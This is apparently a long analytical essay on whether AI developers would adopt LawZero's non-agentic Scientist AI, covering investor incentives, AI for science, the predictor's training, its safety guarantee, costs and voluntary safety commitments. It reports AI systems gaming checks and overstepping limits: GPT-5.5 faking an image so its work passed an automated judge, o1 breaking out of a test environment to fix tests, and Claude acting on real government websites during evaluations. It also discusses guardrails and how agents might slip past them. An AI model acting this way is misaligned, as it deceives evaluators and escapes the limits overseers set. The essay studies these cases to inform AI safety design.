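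Scientist AI might make money from this market by checking agents' work. The center built an automated judge to replace its human evaluators, but the judge accepted GPT-5.5's work almost three times as often as they did. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, and only someone who opened the 3D model would have noticed. A business would presumably pay for the predictor if it could reliably estimate whether a client would accept an agent's work. But the center found that a judge has to operate professional software to examine the files properly, which is a job for an agent. The predictor would therefore need help from a person or from another system that there was reason to trust.

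### Whether investors could force the choice

Anthropic's public shareholders couldn't force its founders to keep selling agents. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before selling shares, describes a single share that gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. Public shareholders have one vote per share, and most of the company's strategic partners have none. A trust, whose members are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders who disliked a switch to Scientist AI therefore couldn't easily argue that the directors owed them the highest possible profit.

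Investors didn't seem to mind that the founders kept control. In June, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, still listed founder control and the future of the trust as unknowns. The filing resolved both in the founders' favor, and buyers then paid more than the $70 to $78 that Anthropic had expected. They may have thought the founders shared their goals. By Mowshowitz's reading, the core of Anthropic's business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. He also concludes that Anthropic will slow down only if the whole industry does. So the founders still have the power to give up agents, but they have told investors that they intend to do nearly the opposite.

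The trust isn't a reliable check on them either. Mowshowitz thinks the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

Investors can also exert power more simply, by declining to invest. If Anthropic needed another $100 billion, it would have to give investors about 6 percent of the company at a pre-investment valuation of $1.5 trillion, but 41 percent at $144 billion. A company that gave up agents while its rivals kept selling them would also have to compete with those rivals for investment.

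OpenAI is more exposed to this pressure. In 2025 it spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). Shares in AI companies fell this October on a report that OpenAI's annualized revenue was much lower than people had believed (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). By the next day, without investors having to hold a vote, OpenAI was trying to reassure them with a revenue target (Rao, 2026, *OpenAI tries to reassure investors with annualized revenue target*).

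Anthropic has more money to spare. It brought in about $3.5 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, and after the share sale it should have well over $200 billion. That would pay for a very large experiment with Scientist AI, but it wouldn't cover the $441 billion of computing that Anthropic must pay for even if it goes unused. The company could run a predictor on the same machines, but it would still need customers who wanted that many predictions.

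Some of the biggest investors in AI companies also sell them computing power. Amazon invested $50 billion in OpenAI in February and Nvidia invested $30 billion, while Anthropic has promised to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon's cloud business over ten years, according to InterCapital. These investors profit when customers use more computing power, and agents that work for days use a great deal of it. They would therefore have reason to dislike a change to level four both as shareholders and as suppliers, even where their shares carry no votes.

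These expectations are not much of an obstacle to guardrails. In the formula above, valuation is proportional to revenue, so a guardrail that blocked 2 percent of Anthropic's paid work would cut its value by about 2 percent, or $30 billion. By comparison, the shares fell about 15 percent between the opening and mid-afternoon on their first day of trading. An agent built on the predictor (level three) would cost investors nothing if it sold as well as current agents. Investors might welcome either change if they feared an expensive accident, but there is little sign that they fear one. On the day Anthropic set its share price, a group of scientists signed a statement calling it "not a safe AI company," and the shares opened 34 percent above that price the next morning.

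## Whether AI for science needs agents

A product that only makes predictions should sell best in science, since researchers spend much of their time and money finding out what is true. Selling one would be level one, the least demanding form of adoption. Google DeepMind has built a scientific AI that doesn't act, AlphaFold, but the company and its rivals have since put much of their effort into agents for scientists.

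### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold 2, which DeepMind presented in 2020, takes a protein's amino acid sequence, compares it with similar sequences from other organisms, and predicts the positions of the protein's atoms. It also gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 for each amino acid.

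AlphaFold isn't an agent, because it only predicts protein structures, and it learned by matching structures that laboratories had already measured. Its training didn't depend on what people later did with its predictions. Bengio and colleagues cite protein folding as the best-known success of the specialized, non-agentic systems they have in mind for science.

DeepMind published the code for AlphaFold 2 in 2021 and opened a free database of predicted protein structures with the European Bioinformatics Institute. A year later the database covered more than 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work. Google's parent company, Alphabet, planned to make money from this kind of AI through drug discovery, and founded Isomorphic Labs in 2021 to do so. Early in 2024 Isomorphic signed agreements with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth $82.5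 million up front and nearly $3 billion more if the projects succeeded.

AlphaFold 3, released that May, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including drugs. This time DeepMind offered outsiders a free server for non-commercial use only. It evidently considered a predictor valuable enough to keep from competitors. But most of the money in the Lilly and Novartis agreements depends on progress toward actual drugs, which fits the doubters' view that buyers pay for finished work.

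### What the newer systems do

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents including Co-Scientist, which is built on a language model. A scientist describes a problem, then some subagents propose hypotheses while others criticize and rank them. After several rounds, the scientist gets a ranked list. The system acts only in a limited sense, by directing its subagents and using software tools, and people still do the laboratory work.

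Co-Scientist's best-known result concerns how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade on the question but not yet published their answer. In 2024, Co-Scientist returned five possible explanations within two days, with the team's own hypothesis at the top.

In another case, Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. Peltz picked two candidates and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. The result is encouraging, but the sample is very small. If Co-Scientist had chosen three of the five drugs at random, it would still have had a 30 percent chance of including both that worked.

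Penadés and Peltz found a ranked list of hypotheses useful, and Scientist AI is supposed to produce that too. AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, relies much more on acting. A person supplies a problem written as code and a way to score solutions. Without supervision, AlphaEvolve then writes many candidate programs, runs them, keeps those with the highest scores and creates new candidates from them. In 2025 it found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the standard method from 1969 requires. It has since helped design Google's chips. Running the programs takes little compute and gives a definite answer, whereas a predictor could only estimate which program would score best.

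OpenAI's November work on proteins combines an agent with non-agentic models. The aim was to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports binding across all five targets it tried. The Chinese report 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) describes the steps:

1. GPT-6.2 received the three-dimensional structure of a target. For one target, a receptor on immune cells, it first proposed how the two proteins might fit together.
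2. It wrote and ran code to explore shapes that would support the fit.
3. Specialized biology models supplied amino acid sequences for the designs and chose which ones to test.
4. OpenAI and the protein company Onava tested 322 designs in the laboratory, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets.

Writing and running code is the agentic part. RFdiffusion is a specialized model that generates protein structures and, like AlphaFold, is not an agent. Its original paper reported a binding rate of 19 percent. At that rate, a laboratory would need to test only about 184 designs to find 35 that bind. The comparison is rough because the two experiments weren't run side by side. GPT-6.2 did better at the easier task of redesigning the binding loops of six existing nanobodies (small antibodies), where 128 of 182 new sequences, or 70 percent, bound.

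The agent's advantage may be that it can do more kinds of work. RFdiffusion designs proteins, whereas a biologist can ask GPT-6.2 for a protein in ordinary language, then have it analyze the results and draft the paper. The gap in quality may also be closing. On MotifBench, a computer test of designing proteins around a required feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8 percent. OpenAI has not yet confirmed that result in the laboratory.

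### Choosing experiments with a predictor

With all of these systems, someone still has to decide which experiment to run next. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good predictor is enough for this, even though it involves planning and so seems to require an agent. They would choose experiments by information gain, the average amount an experiment would reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

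The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If each theory has probability p, then

H = −Σ p × log₂ p.

Two equally likely theories give an entropy of 1 bit, and certainty gives 0. The information gain of an experiment is the entropy now minus the average entropy after seeing the result:

gain = H(now) − Σ P(result) × H(after that result).

Suppose a drug slows a lung disease in mice, and two theories about why are equally likely. The drug may block a harmful enzyme, or it may calm the immune system. Researchers could give the drug to mice bred without the enzyme, or give ordinary mice a double dose and see whether they improve further.

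| Experiment | Chance of improvement under the enzyme theory | Chance of improvement under the immune theory | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mice without the enzyme | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Double dose | 80% | 60% | 0.035 bits |

If the mice without the enzyme improve, the probability of the immune theory rises from 50 to 90 percent. If they don't, the probability of the enzyme theory rises to 90 percent. Either way, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.47. With the double dose, an improvement would raise the probability of the enzyme theory only to 57 percent, and no improvement would lower it to 33 percent. The experiment on mice without the enzyme is therefore about 15 times as informative.

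The calculation needs only arithmetic and the predictor's answers to the kind of question it is built for, such as how likely the mice are to improve if a given theory is true and a given experiment is run. Real laboratories have far too many possible experiments to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train another network to propose experiments, favoring those with a high estimated gain. This network would learn from results simulated by the predictor and would never be rewarded for what happened in a real laboratory.

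The method has limits. If mice without the enzyme cost 20 times as much as a double dose, the double dose would give more information per dollar, and people would have to decide what they could afford. The calculation also covers only theories the system has thought of, though an agent could overlook the right theory just as easily. If the drug works through a third mechanism that doesn't involve the enzyme, mice without the enzyme would improve and the probability given to the false immune theory would rise to 90 percent. Bengio and colleagues accept that nothing guarantees the system will find the best theory, and suggest giving it every theory that scientists have already proposed.

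More worryingly, a network that favors informative experiments might propose tampering with the source of the information, such as an instrument. Bengio and colleagues would exclude tampering from the permitted experiments and use a guardrail to reject dangerous ones. Their argument is convincing for choosing a single experiment, but it doesn't establish whether people can run a long series of them as quickly as an agent could.

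### Closing the loop

In closed-loop research, a system proposes a test, gets the result, revises its hypothesis and proposes another test. AlphaEvolve already does this with tests that run on a computer. In biology, laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI systems, but Zitnik (2026) writes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that the full loop is still "often anecdotal." Zitnik thinks closing it will take agents that can reason over days to months and learn from sparse, delayed and noisy results.

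The time an agent would save depends on how long each test takes. Suppose, using invented figures, that an experiment on cells takes 14 days and researchers need 2 more to study the result and choose the next experiment. An agent that chose instantly would shorten each round from 16 days to 14, or by one-eighth. In an automated laboratory where robots finish a test in 4 hours but the result waits an average of 12 hours for a person to look at it, the agent would shorten each round from 16 hours to 4, so the laboratory could run four times as many. Researchers could avoid some of that wait without an agent by approving a batch of tests in advance, though they would learn less between tests.

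Closed loops therefore favor agents most in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer almost immediately, and least in slow laboratory work. Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) pointed out that biology has seen slower gains from AI than mathematics or physics because it depends on real experiments. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are investing in automated laboratories, which could change this. But Google DeepMind admits that these laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suited to only some fields, and that cells still need time to grow.

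Even in Zitnik's closed loop, scientists choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI continuously reviews hypotheses against the results and records which result bears on which hypothesis. A predictor with a good database could do much of the reviewing and recording.

A laboratory could also connect the predictor directly to its robots. That would turn it into an agent, but it could be a narrow one, limited to one field and that laboratory's equipment. Bengio and colleagues think specialized systems may be enough for most research for now, and they list narrow knowledge and a limited range of actions among the ways to make agents less dangerous. So a developer could get some of the speed of a closed loop without building a general agent.

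### Where scientists are stuck

The best evidence on what scientists need comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. They surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain, and examined 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialized scientific models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and nearly half said their backlog of untested hypotheses was growing (Gamble, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, 2026). Some of the saved time went into checking what the AI had produced (Campus Technology, *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs*, 2026). The hours are the scientists' own estimates, and Google sells AI to scientists, though the finding about growing backlogs does little to promote its products.

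If scientists are limited by how many hypotheses they can test, a longer list won't help them much. Suppose a laboratory has 100 hypotheses, of which 5 are correct, and can test only 10. If it chooses at random, it will find 0.5 correct hypotheses on average. If an agent doubles the list to 200, with 10 correct, the average will still be 0.5. But if a predictor ranks the original 100 and places 3 of the 5 correct ones in the top 10, the laboratory will find all 3 by testing those 10.

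Co-Scientist ranks hypotheses too, so the question is whose ranking scientists can trust. Vivek Natarajan, a leader of the Co-Scientist project, told Google DeepMind that a single invented claim deep in a long answer can ruin the whole answer. He wants models that can identify when their answers are uncertain, and praised AlphaFold for giving a confidence score for each part of a prediction. Nobody has yet worked out how to do the same for open-ended scientific reasoning. LawZero is trying to build something very close to this, so a frontier developer would have a good commercial reason to buy it if it worked.

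But scientists want many things that a predictor can't give them. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. Scientists developing a specific research question typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it. Scientist AI could evaluate an idea, but it wouldn't draft a grant proposal.

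Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use specialized models about as much as they use coding assistants, and that they mostly use specialized and general models for different tasks. A non-agentic product could therefore find customers in science without displacing anything frontier developers already sell.

### What developers chose to sell

OpenAI developed a specialized scientific model, GPT-4b micro, with the biotech company Retro Biosciences to suggest changes to proteins that turn ordinary cells into stem cells. The model proposed variants, and people tested them. When The Decoder reported on it, the model wasn't available to the public, and OpenAI hadn't decided whether to make it a separate tool or build the technology into its reasoning models.

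OpenAI's commercial life sciences product, GPT-Rosalind, can write code and use scientific tools as an agent. *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind* lists Amgen and Moderna among its customers. In September it became available worldwide to organizations that OpenAI approves, with published prices from October, according to *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. OpenAI is managing the risk of misuse by limiting who can use the model rather than by removing its ability to act as an agent.

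Its rivals have also favored general models. Google's Gemini for Science, announced this year, gives researchers three prototypes and has early business partners such as BASF and Bayer Crop Science, according to The Deep View, a technology newsletter. Anthropic offers scientists Claude, the same model it sells to everyone else. Its *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers 207,000 research sessions. Once a company has trained a general model, adapting it for scientists is probably cheaper than building a separate predictor, and the same product can both answer questions and carry out research tasks.

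These companies had narrow predictors, each good at one kind of problem. None had Scientist AI available and turned it down. AlphaFold shows that a frontier developer will build a non-agentic system without a legal mandate when that is the best way to solve a valuable problem, but not that one would choose such a system for safety. DeepMind had no agent that could predict protein structures in 2020, so it gave up nothing by building AlphaFold.

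Developers have kept their predictors after building agents, but increasingly as tools for those agents. Google DeepMind says science suits agents partly because protein and weather models already exist, and OpenAI's protein experiment also relied on specialized models as tools. If developers treated LawZero's predictor this way, an agent such as Co-Scientist might use it to choose which hypotheses to test. The developer would then have adopted Scientist AI at level one, and its agents would be more useful to customers but no safer.

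## Whether a non-agentic design can match agents in capability and cost

Scientist AI would be much easier for companies to adopt if it performed as well as an ordinary model that cost the same to train. Bengio expects it to perform better, while Gwern and other critics expect that any system that doesn't act will fall behind. LawZero appears not to have published a comparison that could settle this, so for now the disagreement is mostly about how the predictor would learn.

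### How the predictor would learn

Suppose someone wrote on a health forum in 2019 that a herbal syrup had cured their cough. An ordinary language model learns to produce sentences like that one. The method that Bengio and colleagues describe in their July paper would train a model to explain why the person wrote it:

1. Software records the post as a "communication act," meaning that a certain person wrote these words on a certain date. The record is true even if the syrup is useless.
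2. A second network, the explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for the post. It must include the claim itself ("the syrup cures coughs"), and it may add others, such as "the writer sells the syrup."
3. The predictor estimates how probable these statements are and how likely they make the post.
4. Training adjusts the predictor until its estimates fit this post and all the other records as well as possible.

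Suppose the predictor starts with a 20 percent probability that the syrup works, and an honest customer would be three times as likely to write the post if the syrup works as if it doesn't. An honest customer's post then raises the probability to 43 percent. But a seller would praise the syrup either way, so a seller's post leaves the probability at 20 percent.

A much smaller set of records states facts directly. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the method wouldn't work without these records, mainly because the model learns from them how to express what is true rather than what somebody said. He considers the outputs of computer programs the most important source. Engineers would decide which databases to treat as factual, so nobody would have to check each statement.

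Facts about programs and mathematics reveal little about politics or psychology, so the model has to generalize the factual form to those fields. If it does this poorly, Bengio expects it to return probabilities far from 0 and 1. Those answers would reflect the model's uncertainty, but few customers would pay for a system that answered 0.5 to most questions about people.

The other change is a rule, called consequence invariance, that training may score the predictor only on how well it explains a fixed set of records, never on what happens after someone uses its answers. For example, a company might have two versions of a forecasting model, one of which tends to predict that shaky banks will fail. Customers read its forecasts and withdraw their money, and the banks fail. If the company then keeps the more accurate version, it will have unintentionally selected the one that causes bank failures.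 Consequence invariance forbids selecting a version this way, but the company may still add the failures to the records for a later training run, and the model may still predict the effects of its own forecasts.

This rule would be inconvenient for a business because a developer could no longer choose the version of the predictor that customers liked best. Choosing that way would reward the model for the effects of its answers.

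### What the guarantee covers

Even with this training, chance could produce a predictor whose errors happened to let a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues try to limit the probability of that. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with giving no answers at all. They then group all possible predictors by how far their answers are from the honest ones. Their theorem is

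probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is harder, and Bengio and colleagues argue for this without proving it. They expect C to be small because training never rewards harm and so doesn't select for dangerous predictors. They expect R to be small because serious harm usually takes many errors that fit together. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users takes 100 wrong approvals per user, or 10,000 in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given error, and the errors were independent, 1 in 10^20,000 predictors would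 make all 10,000.

Bengio and colleagues stress that these numbers are only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the share depends heavily on whether the errors are independent. If all 10,000 errors came from a single mistaken belief, perhaps that encouraging users to drop their friends is harmless, the share could be close to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues accept that a systematic misunderstanding like this would be dangerous, but they think it would be rare because it would tend to conflict with other things the predictor had learned.

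Nobody can calculate C or R directly. Researchers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous predictors in one group, but failing to find any wouldn't prove the claim. The argument also assumes that nobody has rigged the training records, and that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. The second assumption could fail if many answers, each acceptable by itself, added up to something harmful.

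The guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse, which LawZero acknowledged when it announced the paper. It also does not cover mistakes caused by too little data, queries worded to fool the system, or the effects of several predictors interacting. The most important omission for companies is agents built on top of the predictor, because they want to sell agents.

### Building an agent on the predictor

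Suppose a customer asks a level-three agent to get a delayed shipment through customs. The agent's software gets these estimates from the predictor for three possible actions. The figures are invented.

| Action | Chance of success | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Email the customs broker | 60% | 0.1% |
| Resubmit the paperwork | 70% | 0.5% |
| Declare the goods as medical supplies | 90% | 30% |

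With a 1 percent limit on harm, the software rules out the false declaration and resubmits the paperwork.

Having the network evaluate every possible action would be slow, so Bengio also wants to train it to propose actions. But an agent trained separately from its guardrail may find cases that the guardrail gets wrong, much as people find wordings that get around a chatbot's rules. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he would avoid this by training one network to do both jobs. The network would also estimate how reliable its own answers are, and training would keep its proposals away from cases where its harm estimates were unreliable.

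The finished system is an agent, even though the predictor inside it is not. Bengio even calls the guardrail itself "a kind of agentic thing," because it decides what to let through. The system differs from an ordinary agent in that people write its goals into software that others can inspect.

In April Bengio said that the same kind of mathematics would protect the agent. The July paper doesn't prove this and leaves agents to later work. It also warns that training the predictor on feedback about the results of its own interactions would bring back the pressure that the design is meant to remove. A company whose new agent did slightly worse than a rival's would be tempted to train the predictor this way, and might end up with a competitive agent that had lost its safety advantage.

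### Whether systems that act learn better

Gwern argues that a system confined to prediction will be less intelligent and less profitable than an agent, because an agent can also learn how to learn. For example, an agent can choose what to find out next. Suppose a machine part fails above some temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees. An agent can find the limit to within one degree in 10 tests by halving the range each time. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures would need about 2,000 tests on average to do as well.

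Critics of Scientist AI make a related argument that observational data may not be enough to establish cause and effect. For example, health records might show that people who take a vitamin are healthier, either because the vitamin works or because healthy people are more likely to buy it. More records of the same kind may never settle which explanation is right, but giving the vitamin to people chosen at random would.

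Bengio replies that the predictor can learn from actions without taking them. He told 80,000 Hours that it could study records of what any agent did and what happened next. A system that reads the results of the 10 temperature tests can learn as much from them as the agent that chose them, and medical journals contain many randomized trials it could use in the same way. This is a good answer when somebody has already run the right test. Otherwise, the predictor can recommend a test but must wait for people or other software to run it.

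The July paper also allows the predictor to use results from searches, databases and simulations. Separate software calls these tools, and the results may inform an answer but may not be used to reward the predictor for influencing the world.

Practical skills may be harder to learn from records. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, recalled that a year or two earlier models had a great deal of knowledge but were bad at navigating web pages, and that developers had needed a lot of extra training to fix this. Developers could train the predictor on recordings of agents using web pages, and frontier developers presumably have far more of these than LawZero does. But an agent built on the predictor will make mistakes that other agents' recordings may not cover. Bengio accepts that it would need further training as new observations came in, and he hopes to use what other researchers discover about this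 kind of updating, known as continual learning.

Bengio also thinks the predictor may reason better than an agent. An ordinary model's written reasoning can be nonsense and still pass the tests used in training. In Scientist AI, each step is a statement with its own probability, and training penalizes inconsistencies between steps. For example, if the model assigns a 60 percent chance to a bridge's steel being sound, and a 100 percent chance to the bridge falling if the steel isn't sound, it would be inconsistent to assign a 95 percent chance to the bridge standing.

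The design may be able to keep some of the benefits of reinforcement learning. Consequence invariance rules out rewards that favor one future over another, but it seems to allow the explainer to learn by trial and error which explanations best fit the fixed records. This is fairly close to the reasoning training that developers already use.

Another worry is that a capable predictor would become an agent. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of a test environment to fix broken tests. But OpenAI trained o1 partly with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for succeeding, so its behavior is weak evidence about a model that never receives such rewards.

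The critics' argument seems strongest for work in which results come quickly and few people have recorded what happens, such as operating unfamiliar software. It seems weaker for judging whether an action would cause harm, where the answer often depends on things people already know. The predictor therefore looks more promising as a guardrail than as a basis for agents. Every leading model has also been trained with reinforcement learning, so Bengio still has to show that a model can reach the same level without the kinds of reinforcement learning he wants to avoid.

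### Tests so far

LawZero has said that its design involves no trade-off between accuracy and safety. In the July paper, accuracy means how close the predictor comes to the best estimate that its records allow. A predictor could do well by that standard and still be worse than a commercial model at writing software. Bengio and colleagues argue that relabeling the data removes nothing that an ordinary model learns from, so the predictor could in principle predict the next word as an ordinary model does. They say they haven't tested this.

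Bengio described two experiments in April. The first would train small models from scratch, which would show whether the method itself produces a capable model, but only at a small size. The second would fine-tune a larger existing model, meaning give it extra training. This would lose the guarantee, and most of the model's ability would still come from its original training. So even if both experiments succeed, neither will have tested a large model trained entirely with LawZero's method.

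LawZero's *Research* lists an experimental study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion weights. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity during one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances is also a common training technique, so a model might be able to recognize when it is in training. This partly supports Bengio's distrust of ordinary models, but the study doesn't test his non-agentic alternative.

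LawZero's only reported finding about capability is the one mentioned earlier, that most open models lose benchmark points after slight fine-tuning on anything. A control group would help separate that loss from the effect of LawZero's method. Suppose an open model scores 70 on a benchmark, and one copy falls to 63 after LawZero's training while another falls to 64 after the same amount of ordinary training. The method would then account for one of the seven points lost. LawZero could also use questions written after the model's release, which the model's developers couldn't have tuned it to answer.

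### What it would cost

LawZero had raised more than US$35 million by August 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). Bengio gave about the same figure in April 2026, so private donations seem to have grown little in those eight months. Larger contributions came later. In July, Nvidia donated computing power for training and evaluating core parts of the system (LawZero, 2026). In September, LawZero announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million (a little over US$200 million).

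The government money is very little by the standards of frontier AI developers. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, or about $93 million a day, so the government money would have covered less than three days of its spending.

It is plenty for the small experiments, though. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight for every token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 10 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would therefore take 1.2 × 10^23 operations. On chips that each perform 400 trillion operations a second and rent for $2 an hour, that would cost about $170,000.

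The explainer could add a good deal to the cost of training. If the predictor had to weigh many explanations for each record, training might cost 10 times as much. LawZero could afford $1.7 million for a small model, but a company that expected to spend $1 billion on training would not want to spend $10 billion. Bengio expects the cost to be similar to that of current models, and tests on small models should show fairly early whether he is right.

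Bengio told 80,000 Hours that a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent, but he agreed with Wiblin that building an equally capable second model would roughly double the cost. Both claims can be true if the first guardrails are small and later ones have to keep up with stronger agents.

Wiblin was talking about the cost of building the models, which companies could share if one predictor guarded all their agents, but each company would still have to pay to run it. Reading usually takes less computing power than writing, so a guardrail that reads a proposed action and returns a number could be cheaper to run than an agent of the same size. It would be more expensive if it worked through many explanations first. Suppose an agent's work on a task costs $10, a quick check costs $1 and a slow check costs $15. If every task gets a quick check and one in 20 also gets a slow one, the guardrail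 adds an average of $1.75 per task, or 17.5 percent.

### What would count as parity

A fair test of whether a non-agentic design matches agents in capability should include relabeling the data and training the explainer in the design's training cost. The right test also depends on how the company wants to use the design.

| Level | Fair comparison | Result that would show parity |
|---|---|---|
| One: science product | A general model ranking the same hypotheses | At least as many correct hypotheses near the top |
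| Two: guardrail | The company's present monitor, at the same running cost | At least as many harmful actions caught, with no more harmless ones blocked |
| Three: agent built on the predictor | An ordinary agent, at the same cost per task | At least as many tasks completed, without training that breaks consequence invariance |

Level four isn't in the table because parity wouldn't replace the revenue from agents.

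These comparisons have to reward knowledge as well as honesty. If half the statements in a test are true, a model that always answers 0.5 is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about which statements are true. The comparisons also have to cover several sizes of model. If LawZero's models trailed ordinary ones by 2 points at 1 billion parameters, 4 points at 3 billion and 6 points at 10 billion, a frontier developer would expect a much wider gap at the size of its own models. A gap that shrank with size would be a good reason to pay for a larger test.

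Companies may be able to judge a guardrail in 2027, when LawZero plans to demonstrate one. The agent will take longer, perhaps "more years than months," as Bengio said in April. By then, the ordinary agents it has to match will also be more capable.

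## How far companies have accepted costly safety measures without being forced

LawZero has no product to demonstrate yet, so the best evidence of how companies would treat a safer design is how they have treated other safety measures that required time or money. They have accepted more of these than the prisoner's dilemma would suggest. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training its most capable models and scrapped a new one shortly before its release, and Anthropic postponed its next model. But these measures only delayed agents or limited who could use them, and companies have also backed out of some earlier promises.

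### Promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and Apple joined them a year later. Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether the 16 companies had kept the commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They divided the commitments into 30 specific actions and gave each company a point for every action that its own publications showed it had taken by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company and agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest.

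The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple came last with 13. The results for individual actions varied even more.

| What the companies promised | Companies that showed they had done it (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Report what their models can do | 16 |
| Report inappropriate uses | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
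| Share information with the government | 2 |
| Test models for all the listed risks | 2 |
| Run a program to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Reporting what a model can do also advertises it, and Wang and colleagues attribute the perfect score in this area to market forces. Companies did much worse on protecting their models' weights from theft, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. Some may have good defenses that they prefer not to describe. Secrecy is a less likely explanation for the low scores on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, where the average was 34 percent, because a reward attracts nobody unless the company announces it. Cost doesn't explain every low score, since no company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is fairly cheap.

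It is hard to tell from these scores whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may have been doing many of these things already. None of the eight commitments involved holding back a product. A high score is therefore only weak evidence that a company would accept a design that cost it sales.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers more demanding measures. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and the companies' answers to a survey. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) lists their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 respectively, on a scale where an A is worth 4. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

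All nine companies did worst on "existential safety," which covers their plans for controlling AI that could threaten humanity. The best grade in this category was a C-, a slight improvement on the previous edition, in which every company received a D or an F (Fortune, 2025).

The grades are opinions, and some of the people behind them have ties to Bengio. The institute was an early donor to LawZero, and two of the seven reviewers belong to Mila, which Bengio founded. The grades also cover evidence only up to June 3, before the most expensive examples of restraint.

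### Restraint, from the cheapest to the most expensive

In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). The suspension makes the tests less realistic but doesn't affect customers. No law seems to have required it, but Anthropic had an obvious reason to act before it was ordered to, because its model had been misbehaving on government websites.

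Limiting who can buy a model costs more. Anthropic offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Everyone else can buy Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, so Anthropic loses only the sales that depend on the blocked abilities. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to cross the company's own "critical" threshold for hacking ability. It initially sold the model only to businesses, to give them time to fix their vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Businesses already supply just over half of OpenAI's revenue, so the company could accept this limit fairly easily.

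Government pressure may explain part of this caution. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Stan called this a White House shutdown in *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (2026). Anthropic may still decide for itself who gets Mythos 5.2, but it knows the government can force it to withdraw a model if officials object to the release.

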